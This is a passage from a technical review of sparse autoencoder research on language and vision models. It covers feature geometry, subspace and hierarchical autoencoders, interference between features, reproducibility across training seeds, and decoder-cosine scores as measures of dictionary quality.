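Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether decoder geometry can regroup such features. They compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Cosine similarity between decoder directions did not separate the three groups. The probability that one feature fires when another does worked much better, as did an Ising model, a model from physics used here to estimate how strongly each pair of features promotes or suppresses each other's firing after accounting for all the other features. With the Ising model, they also found an unexpected group of features related to measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text.

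This appears to contradict the circle paper, whose team found the weekday features by cosine similarity and got nothing interesting from a measure of how often features fire together. The two results can both be right, because directions that cover neighbouring parts of a curve have high cosines, while directions that serve as its coordinate axes can be orthogonal. The newer comparison covers only nine features. If Bhalla and colleagues chose them as they did in their reconstruction tests, by repeatedly adding the feature that explained the most of what remained, that method would have favoured directions that differ from one another. Still, the comparison shows that a search by cosine alone can miss features that belong together.

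### Autoencoders that learn subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi propose replacing single directions with small groups of decoder columns in their Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA). The encoder keeps the groups with the largest total activity and sets the others to zero. Within an active group, every coordinate can take any value, positive or negative, so using fewer coordinates has no advantage. A separate penalty reduces the number of dimensions a group uses if its feature doesn't need them all.

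The columns inside a group have no individual meaning, because we could rotate them, change the encoder to match, and get the same reconstructions from the group. The angles between these columns are therefore arbitrary, and only the angles between whole groups are informative.

For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 groups of six columns, with 20 groups active per token, and compared them with ordinary autoencoders that had the same totals of 24,576 columns and 120 active units. In the table, reconstruction is the share of the language model's predictive performance that remains. Family absorption measures how much of a concept such as "weekday" is represented outside its main features, averaged over ten families of concepts. Member prediction is the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts the particular weekday, colour or country from a group or from up to six ordinary units.

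| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Family absorption | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

SASA did better on absorption but worse on reconstruction, and its groups were harder to describe in a sentence. The result for member prediction may be partly due to the selection rule. Dalili and Mahdavi chose units by how well each one detected the whole family, which could exclude a unit that fires only on Tuesdays, even though it would be ideal for identifying them. The absorption scores don't depend on this rule in the same way. Reducing the groups to two columns raised family absorption to 43.4%, so the improvement in absorption seems to come mainly from the larger groups.

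They also trained SASA on Mistral 7B and found that a single group contained the months in a complete ring. In prompts that called for a month name, removing the group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of one from 86.1% to 40.9%. In other prompts, adding a vector from the group raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%. Vectors of the same length from the weekday group or in random directions raised it to at most 8.3%.

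In experiments with known subspaces, they counted how many units of a TopK autoencoder accounted for 90% of its contribution to each feature. With $k=64$, the count was about 32 for 16-dimensional features and about 8 for four-dimensional ones. Both are close to $2m$, the number at which the autoencoders of Michaud and colleagues levelled off. When $k$ fell to 32, the count for 16-dimensional features rose to 647, while the count for four-dimensional ones barely changed. We would expect this from the covering argument, because higher-dimensional features run short of active units first.

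Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA's best solution puts a feature in a single group, but only for data that comes from that feature alone. The theorem does not cover whether the encoder picks the right groups when several features are present.

### Parents, children and right angles

The same question about placement arises for hierarchies. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, predict that a parent concept is orthogonal to the differences among its children. If $p$ is the vector for "animal", and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are those for "mammal" and "bird", then

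$$p\cdot(c_1-c_2)=0 .$$

The inner product here is computed after a linear rescaling of the space. Theory predicts right angles because making a text more about animals should not change whether a mammal or a bird is the more likely next word. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories, and found the predicted right angles in the language model Gemma.

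Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that these right angles are trivial in high-dimensional spaces. They found similar results in settings, including random ones, that should not produce them.

A simple case shows why random categories can pass. Choose two sets of unrelated words, let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be their average vectors, and call the average of those two the parent. Then

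$$p\cdot(c_1-c_2)=\tfrac12(c_1+c_2)\cdot(c_1-c_2)=\tfrac12\big(\|c_1\|^2-\|c_2\|^2\big),$$

which is zero whenever the two children have the same length. The meaning of the words plays no part. Even if the children are at right angles and one is 10% longer, the cosine between the parent and the difference is only about 0.1. With random word vectors in a high-dimensional space, averages over sets of the same size have nearly the same length, so the test would almost always succeed.

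The right angles are therefore weak evidence that a model encodes the hierarchy, though they don't contradict the theory. It is more informative to compare all the cosines with the hierarchy, as Park and colleagues did using the distances between the same concepts in WordNet. Their control was to shuffle the concept vectors, which would leave the overall distribution of cosines unchanged but destroy any match with the hierarchy. The co-occurrence study's prediction that successive components separate broad categories before narrow ones is also less likely to hold by chance. The study concludes that hierarchical geometry is real but need not depend on exactly orthogonal concepts.

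### Hierarchies in trained autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder tends to split or absorb a parent feature, so the dictionary may not contain a hierarchy even if the language model represents one. In 2025, Costa and colleagues tried to address this with an autoencoder that uses matching pursuit as its encoder. After each step, the rest of the activation is orthogonal to the direction just used. This suits a hierarchy in which the part a child feature adds to its parent is orthogonal to the parent.

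For example, let a labrador's activation be $d_1+0.5\,d_2$, where $d_1$ is the dog direction and $d_2$ is an orthogonal labrador direction. Matching pursuit picks $d_1$ first and then $d_2$, so both features are correctly active. But suppose the dictionary also contains a feature along $d_1+0.5\,d_2$. Its inner product with the activation is 1.12, compared with 1 for the dog feature, so matching pursuit picks the combined feature first. This leaves no residual, and the dog feature stays off. Matching pursuit can use a good hierarchy if training finds one, but it doesn't rule out absorption.

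Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six designs, including this one, on three image encoders. By their criteria, a child in a meaningful hierarchy should be more specific than its parent and rarely fire without it. The parent should often have at least one active child, and its strength should rise with its children's strengths. For most designs, they built the hierarchy by linking features according to how often one fired when the other did.

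On CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, about a third of the TopK features formed sensible but mostly shallow groups. Parent features rarely fired together with any of their children, and when they did, their activation strengths were poorly matched. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, because a strong child weakens its parent without switching it off. A design that trains on several sparsity levels at once did best, with about 1,100 features at the third level or deeper. In one of its hierarchies, "birds" included chickens, which divided into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also included angels. Another placed swimming pools and billiards under "pool", probably because the captions CLIP learned from use that word for both.

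One design fixed a hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each. This guaranteed the right firing pattern, but the children were generally no more specific than their parents.

The matching-pursuit autoencoder produced no hierarchy on CLIP and only one parent with its children on the image encodings of Gemma 4. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to its training, which discourages similar features from firing together. Since they built the hierarchies from joint firing, the lack of one for CLIP could in principle result from their method. They obtained a CLIP hierarchy with a different measure of similarity, but its children were almost never more specific than their parents. The autoencoder designs otherwise ranked similarly on all three encoders, which suggests that how the autoencoders are trained limits these hierarchies more than the encoders do.

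## Comparisons across autoencoder designs and training runs

The hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues found depended heavily on the design of the autoencoder, even when the image encodings were the same. One way to tell how much of a dictionary's geometry comes from the model and how much from the autoencoder is to hold the activations fixed and change either the design or the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's initial weights. Whatever changes between such runs can't be a property of the model alone.

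### Which concepts a design can isolate

An encoder first computes a vector, $v=W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}$, and then makes it sparse. Hindupur and colleagues show that for several designs the second step is a projection, which returns the allowed code closest to $v$. For ReLU, the allowed codes are those without negative entries. TopK also requires that they have at most $k$ non-zero entries. If $v=(1.2,\,-1,\,0.6)$, ReLU gives $(1.2,\,0,\,0.6)$ and TopK with $k=1$ gives $(1.2,\,0,\,0)$.

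This step determines the shape of the region where a unit fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU unit fires only on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose the activations lie on a line, in clusters at −3, 1 and 3. Any half-line that contains 1 also contains −3 or 3, so no ReLU unit can fire for the middle cluster alone.

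A TopK unit fires only when its reading is among the $k$ largest, so the region where it fires can have several flat sides. But without offsets, tripling an activation triples every reading and leaves their order unchanged, so the clusters at 1 and 3 would activate the same units. TopK's fixed number of active units also suits data in which all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, which compares each activation with a learned landmark $w_i$ for every unit:

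$$z=\mathrm{sparsemax}\big(-\kappa\|x-w_1\|^2,\ \dots,\ -\kappa\|x-w_F\|^2\big).$$

Here $\kappa$ is a scaling constant, and sparsemax is the projection onto non-negative codes whose entries sum to 1. It would turn the readings in the earlier example into $(0.8,\,0,\,0.2)$. The number of active units can vary between inputs. With $\kappa=1$ and landmarks at −3, 1 and 3, the centre of each cluster activates only its own unit.

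One comparison of the designs used F1 score, which is 1 if a unit fires on every example of a concept and on nothing else. On clusters of points in the plane, the best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for one that no straight line could. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters.

A second experiment used five clusters in 128 dimensions, each spread over a different number of dimensions from 6 to 126. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more units for the higher-dimensional clusters, and their error stayed below 20% for nearly all of them in most settings.

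Two further experiments used activations from trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had units that identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On DINOv2 activations for ten classes of images, SpaDE again had the highest scores, including perfect scores for a few classes, such as French horns and petrol pumps.

These tests favour SpaDE because each concept is a cluster or class and the concepts are mutually exclusive, which Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge was their focus. A method like SpaDE, which works by distance to landmarks, may do less well on language model tokens, which are supposed to contain many features at once. Still, the synthetic experiments show that the shape of the regions where a design's units fire can make it miss a concept that is plainly present in the data.

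The design can also change what the decoder's columns mean. SpaDE's strengths add up to 1, so its reconstruction is a weighted average of the columns, plus the offset. The columns act as points that the reconstruction lies between, so the angles between them are not comparable with those in an ordinary dictionary.

### Overlap weighted by use

An overlap between two directions has no effect on a reconstruction unless both features are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ as

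$$I_{ij}=c_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between their directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average of $z_iz_j$ over those inputs. The following values are invented to show how the three factors combine.

| Pair of features | Cosine | Active together | Average product of strengths | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
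| Close, but never active together | 0.9 | 0% | – | 0 |
| Rarely active together, but strongly | 0.3 | 0.1% | 50 | 0.015 |
| Often active together, but weakly | 0.05 | 10% | 3 | 0.015 |
| Pointing partly apart | −0.2 | 5% | 2 | −0.02 |

Judged by coherence alone, the first pair would stand out, even though it never interferes. The second and third pairs have the same effective interference for different reasons, so Costa and Tolooshams recommend looking at the three factors as well as their product.

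The definition builds on the identity that Fel and colleagues used, which splits the squared length of the reconstruction into contributions from single features and from pairs. Costa and Tolooshams call a positive contribution from a pair constructive and a negative one destructive, but the sign doesn't show whether the reconstruction is good.

Effective interference can be 0 even when the features are wrong. If "dog" and "labrador" have orthogonal directions and both fire on labradors, their effective interference is 0 because their cosine is 0. If the labrador unit has absorbed the dog direction, the cosine is 0.71, but effective interference is still 0 because the two units never fire together.

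### Four ways for an encoder to handle overlap

Suppose two unit-length feature directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ have cosine similarity 0.3, and an activation is $x=2d_1+d_2$. An encoder tied to the decoder computes $d_1\cdot x=2.3$ for the first feature, although its true strength is 2. The extra 0.3 comes from the overlap with $d_2$. Costa and Tolooshams identify four ways to remove it, and a trained autoencoder can combine them.

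The first is to make the two directions orthogonal. This is the only way available if the encoder is tied to a decoder with columns of length 1 and has no offsets. Take an input on which exactly two features are active. After a gradient step of small size $\eta$, the cosine between their directions is about

$$c_{ij}\big(1-2\eta\,\|z_id_i-z_jd_j\|^2\big).$$

Each such input moves the two directions closer to a right angle. This doesn't happen for features that never fire together, so training should make directions more orthogonal only between features that do. The proof covers one input and one small step that leaves the same two units active.

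The second way is a negative offset, which Costa and Tolooshams call the bias. It can cancel the average excess:

$$b_i=-\sum_{j\ne i}c_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[z_j\mid z_i>0].$$

In the example this is −0.3, which is exactly right when the second feature has strength 1. At strength 2, the reading is again too high by 0.3.

The third way is to scale the encoder row by a gain

$$\alpha_i=\left(1+\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}c_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[z_j\mid z_i>0]}{\mathbb{E}[z_i\mid z_i>0]}\right)^{-1}.$$

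Here that is $1/1.15\approx0.87$, and $0.87\times2.3=2$. The correction is exact as long as the two strengths stay in the same proportion.

The fourth way is to give the encoder its own direction. The row $(d_1-0.3\,d_2)/0.91$ has inner product 1 with $d_1$ and 0 with $d_2$, so it gives the first feature's strength correctly however strong the two features are. But the ideal row depends on which other features are active, and the encoder must use the same row for every input, so it can only approximate the ideal, another example of the amortisation gap.

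### The same activations with different encoders

Costa and Tolooshams trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, where activations have 768 dimensions. They used TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of tokens, so $k$ is an average per token. They targeted 40 active features per token. For each type, they began with a tied encoder without offsets or gains, then allowed offsets, gains, both, or a separate encoder.

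The decoders started as random directions of length 1, so the start of each run served as a matched random control. In the constrained autoencoders, the average squared cosine between directions rose during training, while squared effective interference peaked and then fell. Training thus made the directions overlap more on average than random ones, but reduced overlap where it affected the reconstruction.

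With the most constrained encoder, pairs of features that were often and strongly active together had directions with cosines near zero or slightly negative. With offsets, gains or a separate encoder, many such pairs had positive cosines. The learned offsets and gains were close to the values that the two formulas predict, particularly for TopK and BatchTopK. In separate encoders, each feature's row had inner products near zero with the decoder directions of features that often fired with it, although those directions overlapped with the feature's own decoder direction.

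Separate encoders also reconstructed better, with unexplained variance falling from 11.8% to 8.3% for TopK. In these autoencoders, the absolute values of the positive and negative interference terms added up to 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length, and 15–25% remained after the terms partly cancelled. Published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, trained by other researchers, also showed substantial effective interference. Most of the results come from a single seed, but the same pattern appeared in four types of autoencoder, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

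All these runs used the same language model, layer and width, and nearly the same number of active features, so the change in overlap among features that fire together comes from the encoder. Li and colleagues, and Fel and colleagues, found that such features tend to have similar directions. Part of that tendency may come from using an encoder flexible enough to handle the overlap.

### How many features come back

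Changing only the random seed is a stricter test of whether the activations determine the features. If they do, two runs should learn the same directions in a different order. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared pairs of TopK autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order. The paper matched encoder rows and decoder directions separately, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. It counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

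By this rule, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The share fell with wider dictionaries or larger $k$, and rose with longer training. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

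Many unmatched features looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description predicted its activations well. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

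Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely report how well runs agree, and they propose a score for it. After matching the $F$ features of two dictionaries one-to-one, they average the absolute cosines:

$$\frac1F\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{F}|d_i\cdot d'_{\sigma(i)}| ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the matching. They call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M reached about 0.80. By a rough estimate, two random dictionaries of this shape would score about 0.14, so the agreement is real. Song and colleagues had, however, tried several settings and kept those with the highest score, so 0.80 shows what is attainable and may be well above the usual value.

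The random baseline matters more in the synthetic test, which had 16 true features in eight dimensions. Measured against the true features, TopK scored 0.97 and a standard ReLU autoencoder scored 0.63. But 16 random directions in so few dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard autoencoder had recovered almost nothing.

In their other synthetic tests, the score between runs fell when the dictionary was the wrong size. With 160 units for 80 true features, the learned features scored 0.95 against the true ones but only 0.77 against each other across runs, because different surplus units survived each time. With 80 units for 800 features, the two scores were 0.75 and 0.60.

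Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are correct, though. In the experiment with two colours and two shapes, the L1 penalty favoured the diagonal directions regardless of the seed, so two runs could agree perfectly on the wrong features.

### Why the reported shares differ

A share of 42% and a score of 0.80 are not directly comparable, because the first is the fraction of cosines above a threshold and the second is an average of cosines. The share also depends heavily on the threshold. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46° apart, and each accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. Costa and Tolooshams compared three runs of each autoencoder type, matching each feature to its nearest neighbour in another run.

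| Type | Average cosine with nearest neighbour | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.71 | 61% | 25% |
| TopK | 0.55 | 31% | 9% |
| BatchTopK | 0.44 | 19% | 6% |
| Matryoshka | 0.43 | 16% | 3% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removes more than half of the matches for every type.

The matching rule has less effect. A nearest-neighbour rule lets several features share one partner, so its cosines are never lower than those from one-to-one matching. Paulo and Belrose found that most features had the same cosine under both rules. Song and colleagues ignore the sign of the cosine, which could count two opposite features as a match. In Costa and Tolooshams's runs, ignoring the sign raised the TopK average only from 0.548 to 0.552.

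So the matching rule can't explain why TopK scored 0.80 in one study and 0.55 in the other, with the same model, layer and autoencoder width. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens and selected their settings for agreement. Costa and Tolooshams trained on 200 million tokens and changed the order of the data as well as the initial weights.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each feature reappears in another training run. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features and $k=64$, and counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average probability was about 75%. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. Training for up to 10 billion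 tokens reduced the share of features in this last group only to about 8%.

Features that recur across training runs tend to be those that fire often. In GPT-2, the stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18%. In the Pythia autoencoders of Song and colleagues, the average cosine between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features responded more often to word fragments, capitals and punctuation. Removing unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features.

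The studies disagree on which design is most stable. In GPT-2, an L1 autoencoder with 62 active features per token had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, while TopK at $k=64$ had 52% stable and 10% unstable features. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found TopK more stable than standard ReLU, but they chose the best settings for each design separately, and their ReLU autoencoder had many rarely active features that lowered its average stability.

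L1 may be more stable because its penalty depends on the angles between the directions of nested features. As shown earlier, TopK can reconstruct these features equally well with different angles, so the random seed may determine which angles it learns. In GPT-2, however, the more stable L1 autoencoder explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

### Stability by restricting the directions

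*Archetypal SAE* (2025) takes a more direct approach by requiring each decoder column to lie in the convex hull of real activations, a restriction Fel and colleagues also used for DINOv2. The rest of the autoencoder can stay the same, whether it uses TopK or JumpReLU. The paper tested five existing dictionary learning methods on four vision models, at five levels of sparsity. Small changes to the training data could change an ordinary autoencoder's dictionary considerably. Traditional methods were more stable but reconstructed the data less well. The restriction made autoencoders more stable.

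Stability achieved this way is weaker evidence about the model, since a method that always returned the same directions would be perfectly stable whatever the data. The restriction can also make the directions overlap. If all activations share a large common component, every weighted average of them will too, unless researchers subtract that component first.

Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to recur across runs. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. This method avoids a trade-off between stability and accuracy but requires training several autoencoders first.

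### Different features with the same overall geometry

Two dictionaries can have the same geometry without sharing any features, for example if one is a rotated copy of the other. Two large random dictionaries of the same shape also have almost identical histograms of pairwise cosines, although no direction in one is close to any direction in the other.

In the dictionaries trained by Costa and Tolooshams, the overall squared cosine and the effective interference developed in much the same way across three seeds. This was true even for Matryoshka autoencoders, where only 16% of features had a match above 0.7. A measurement can therefore be highly repeatable even when most of the features behind it are not.

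Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one run were concentrated in certain dimensions, which also described the unstable features of other runs well. The runs seem to cover the same part of the activation space but divide it up differently. Measured by effective number of dimensions, unstable features filled 59–65% of the space and stable features about 80%. Some of this difference would arise by chance, because there were only about a fifth as many unstable features as stable ones, and a smaller random set covers the space less evenly.

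They reproduced the effect with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the directions they learned for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that such a mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that all unstable features in GPT-2 arise this way. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, so the stable ones depend on what the model has learned.

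### Claims about "the model's features"

The evidence needed for a claim about how a model's features are arranged depends on the claim. For an overall property, such as the average overlap or the spread of the eigenvalues, one seed may be enough, because runs so far agree on such properties. The claim still needs testing on more than one autoencoder design, because a less constrained encoder can change the overlap between features that fire together. Agreement among designs would strengthen the claim, though designs with similar objectives could share a bias.

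Claims about particular features, such as a parent with its children or a ring of months, also need to be checked across several seeds. Training with a different seed might not produce the same features, or might produce them at different angles. The Gemma Scope dictionaries are less useful for this check than their number suggests. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all of them started from the same random seed, so similarities between two of them may come partly from that shared start.

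The strongest evidence comes from an intervention that doesn't depend on the dictionary. Engels and colleagues moved activations within the plane of the weekday circle, and the model's answers changed. An autoencoder trained with another seed might cover the same plane with different directions, but that wouldn't affect this result.

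## Tests of geometry as a measure of quality

People who train sparse autoencoders on a language model end up with several candidate dictionaries. A geometric score would be a convenient way to choose between them if it tracks quality, which four tests can check. On synthetic data, the score should improve as the dictionary recovers more of the true features. On a real model, it should predict how useful the dictionary is for tasks such as detecting a concept. A trained dictionary should score better than a random one. Finally, the score should still track quality when people train or select dictionaries to improve it.

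Reconstruction error at a given sparsity, the usual measure of quality, does not meet the first requirement. The evidence for this comes from the same work that provides the strongest support for a geometric score.

### What happens when $k$ is too small

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso study autoencoders whose $k$ differs from the number of true features active at once. Most of their experiments use BatchTopK, where $k$ is an average, so it can be a fraction.

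Their smallest example has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. One feature is positively correlated with the other four. With $k=2$, the autoencoder learned all five directions. With $k=1.8$, it moved away from the correct dictionary even though training started there, and each of the other four directions gained a positive component of the correlated feature. When the correlation was negative, this component was negative, and when there was no correlation, the directions stayed correct. Negative correlations are common in language, so a direction for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

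The cause is the reconstruction error. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1, and only one unit can fire at a time. A unit that points exactly along feature 1 misses feature 2 whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4. If we tilt the unit by an angle $\varphi$ towards feature 2, the error becomes

$$0.4\sin^2\varphi+0.4\,(1-\sin 2\varphi),$$

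which is lowest at about 32°, where it is 0.153. This calculation, like the proof it comes from, keeps a second unit fixed along feature 2. If that unit could move too, it would settle on the sum of the two features and bring the error to zero, which is also a mixture.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more than $k$ active features. Their proof assumes an autoencoder without an offset, in which case a small positive admixture of another feature always lowers the error, even if the features are uncorrelated. The autoencoders in the experiments have an offset that absorbs the average, so the sign of the mixing followed the correlation, as in the earlier calculation for feature hedging.

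A larger experiment had 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At $k=11$, the autoencoder found the true directions. At $k=18$ it mixed some of them but still learned many correctly, while at $k=5$ every unit mixed them. The autoencoder's average squared error at $k=5$ was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true directions with the same $k$, so a comparison by sparsity and reconstruction would favor the incorrect dictionary.

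The damage is also hard to undo. Autoencoders that started with $k=2$ and went up to 11 during training did not end up with the correct features, whereas those that started at 20 and came down to 11 did.

### The mean absolute cosine as a guide to $k$

If many directions each contain part of the same feature, they should be more similar to one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use the mean absolute cosine over all pairs of directions as their score, which they call decoder pairwise cosine similarity.

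Their theoretical justification is short. Let the true directions $g_1,\dots,g_F$ and one more direction $u$ all be at right angles, and let the learned directions be

$$d_i=\sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\;g_i+\gamma_i\,u .$$

The cosine between directions $i$ and $j$ is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. The score is therefore zero for the correct dictionary and positive when at least two directions contain some of $u$.

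This assumes that the true features fit into the space at right angles, without superposition. With superposition, mixing has to be distinguished from chance overlaps. For random true directions in 2,304 dimensions, the score is 0.0166 without mixing. By my estimate, it rises to 0.0185 if every learned direction contains $u$ with $\gamma=0.1$, and to 0.040 if $\gamma=0.2$. But if only a tenth of the directions contain $u$ with $\gamma=0.2$, mixing affects just 1% of pairs and the score rises only to 0.0169. Because the score is an average, it responds to mixing throughout the dictionary but hardly at all to mixing in one part of it. It therefore suits the case where $k$ is too small, which affects every unit.

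In the experiment with 50 features, the score was lowest at the true value of 11 across five seeds, though the printed firing rates add up to 9.9, so I wouldn't rely on the exact position. JumpReLU autoencoders gave a similar curve. When the 50 features shared 40 dimensions, the minimum was still close to the true value. With only 25 units, the minimum moved to 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. The directions at that minimum still contained parts of the missing features because of hedging, so the lowest score can identify the best $k$ for a given width even when the dictionary is incorrect.

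As a substitute for the true features in language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used more than 100 probing tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In each task, a classifier has to detect a known property of the text from only a few of the autoencoder's units. The dictionaries in the first two rows had 32,768 features.

| Model and layer | Design | Where the mean absolute cosine is lowest |
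|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | At a clear minimum |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | Somewhere in a long, shallow stretch |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Around $k=200$ |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Around $k=250$–300 |

Probing accuracy peaked near what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the elbow, the point just before the score rises steeply as $k$ gets smaller, and not always at the minimum. In the first two rows, the elbow was at a $k$ of about 200. A person has to pick out the elbow by eye, and this rule differs from the one that worked in the toy experiments. However, the steep rise at low $k$ appeared in both models and coincided with poor probing. Most of the public autoencoders in their survey have fewer than 100 active features, which by this evidence is too few.

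The agreement was weaker at high $k$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect no single $k$ is correct, because at $k=750$ some units seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each unit, which may be why its score and its probing accuracy both suffered less.

They also tried to optimise the score indirectly, by adjusting $k$ during training to lower it. This worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, and it isn't yet reliable. The score is nearly flat when $k$ is just above its best value, it responds to a change in $k$ only after many steps, and overshooting can damage the dictionary permanently.

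### Training for right angles

A more direct approach is to add a penalty on similar directions to the training loss. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise high cosine similarities between features, using a procedure whose cost grows only in proportion to the size of the dictionary. (A penalty over all pairs would grow with its square.) They trained on several models and layers and compared the results with existing autoencoders:

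| Measure | Change with the penalty |
|---|---|
| Number of distinct features | 9% more |
| Feature absorption | 65% less |
| Merging of independent features into one | 15% less |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 6% better |
| Other downstream tasks | About the same |

The spurious-correlation test checks whether switching off selected units stops a classifier from relying on an unwanted cue. These headline results don't include reconstruction error, and equal performance on other tasks is not a measure of it. A penalty can't lower the minimum reconstruction error that a given design could reach, though it may leave it unchanged.

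For nested features under TopK, a cosine penalty may not increase the reconstruction error at all, because that error doesn't fix the angle between parent and child. The penalty then makes it a right angle, which is correct if the true directions are orthogonal. But if the true child direction leans towards its parent, the penalty produces a wrong direction without increasing the reconstruction error.

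An L1 penalty conflicts with a penalty on overlap between directions. Suppose labradors make up a fraction $q$ of inputs, and we add $\rho c^2$ to the loss, where $c$ is the cosine between the "dog" and "labrador" directions. Adding a small share $t$ of the dog direction to the labrador direction reduces total activation strength, which lowers the L1 term by about $\lambda q t$, but it raises the overlap term by about $\rho t^2$. The best share is therefore $\lambda q/(2\rho)$, which shrinks as $\rho$ grows but never reaches zero. The dog unit still fires on labradors, at strength $1-t$. A test based only on whether the unit fires would count this as no absorption, so some tilt could remain even after a large drop in an absorption score.

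Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, used a penalty on the squared cosines to make interventions more precise. They inserted a TopK autoencoder with 65,536 features and $k=20$ after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned it on mathematical word problems, once for each of four penalty weights. Then they froze the decoder and fine-tuned the language model around it.

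Accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, did not differ significantly between the four versions. Reconstruction may still have been affected, because the language model could have adapted to whatever the autoencoder lost.

For the intervention, they found 12 features for male first names and swapped one for another in 30 problems, which gave 3,960 combinations. Each swap should change only the name, not the answer to the problem. The new name appeared in 74.9% of outputs with the strictest penalty and in 62.2% without a penalty. They also compared the output with the original solution by measuring the share of the original text that survived in order and how much the set of active features changed.

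| Penalty weight | Text preserved (higher is better) | Change in active features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The directions became more orthogonal at every step, but by these two measures the weaker penalties gave worse results than no penalty, and the strictest gave only slightly better results. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a name does not affect the arithmetic, so it is unclear whether the method would isolate a feature that the model's reasoning depends on.

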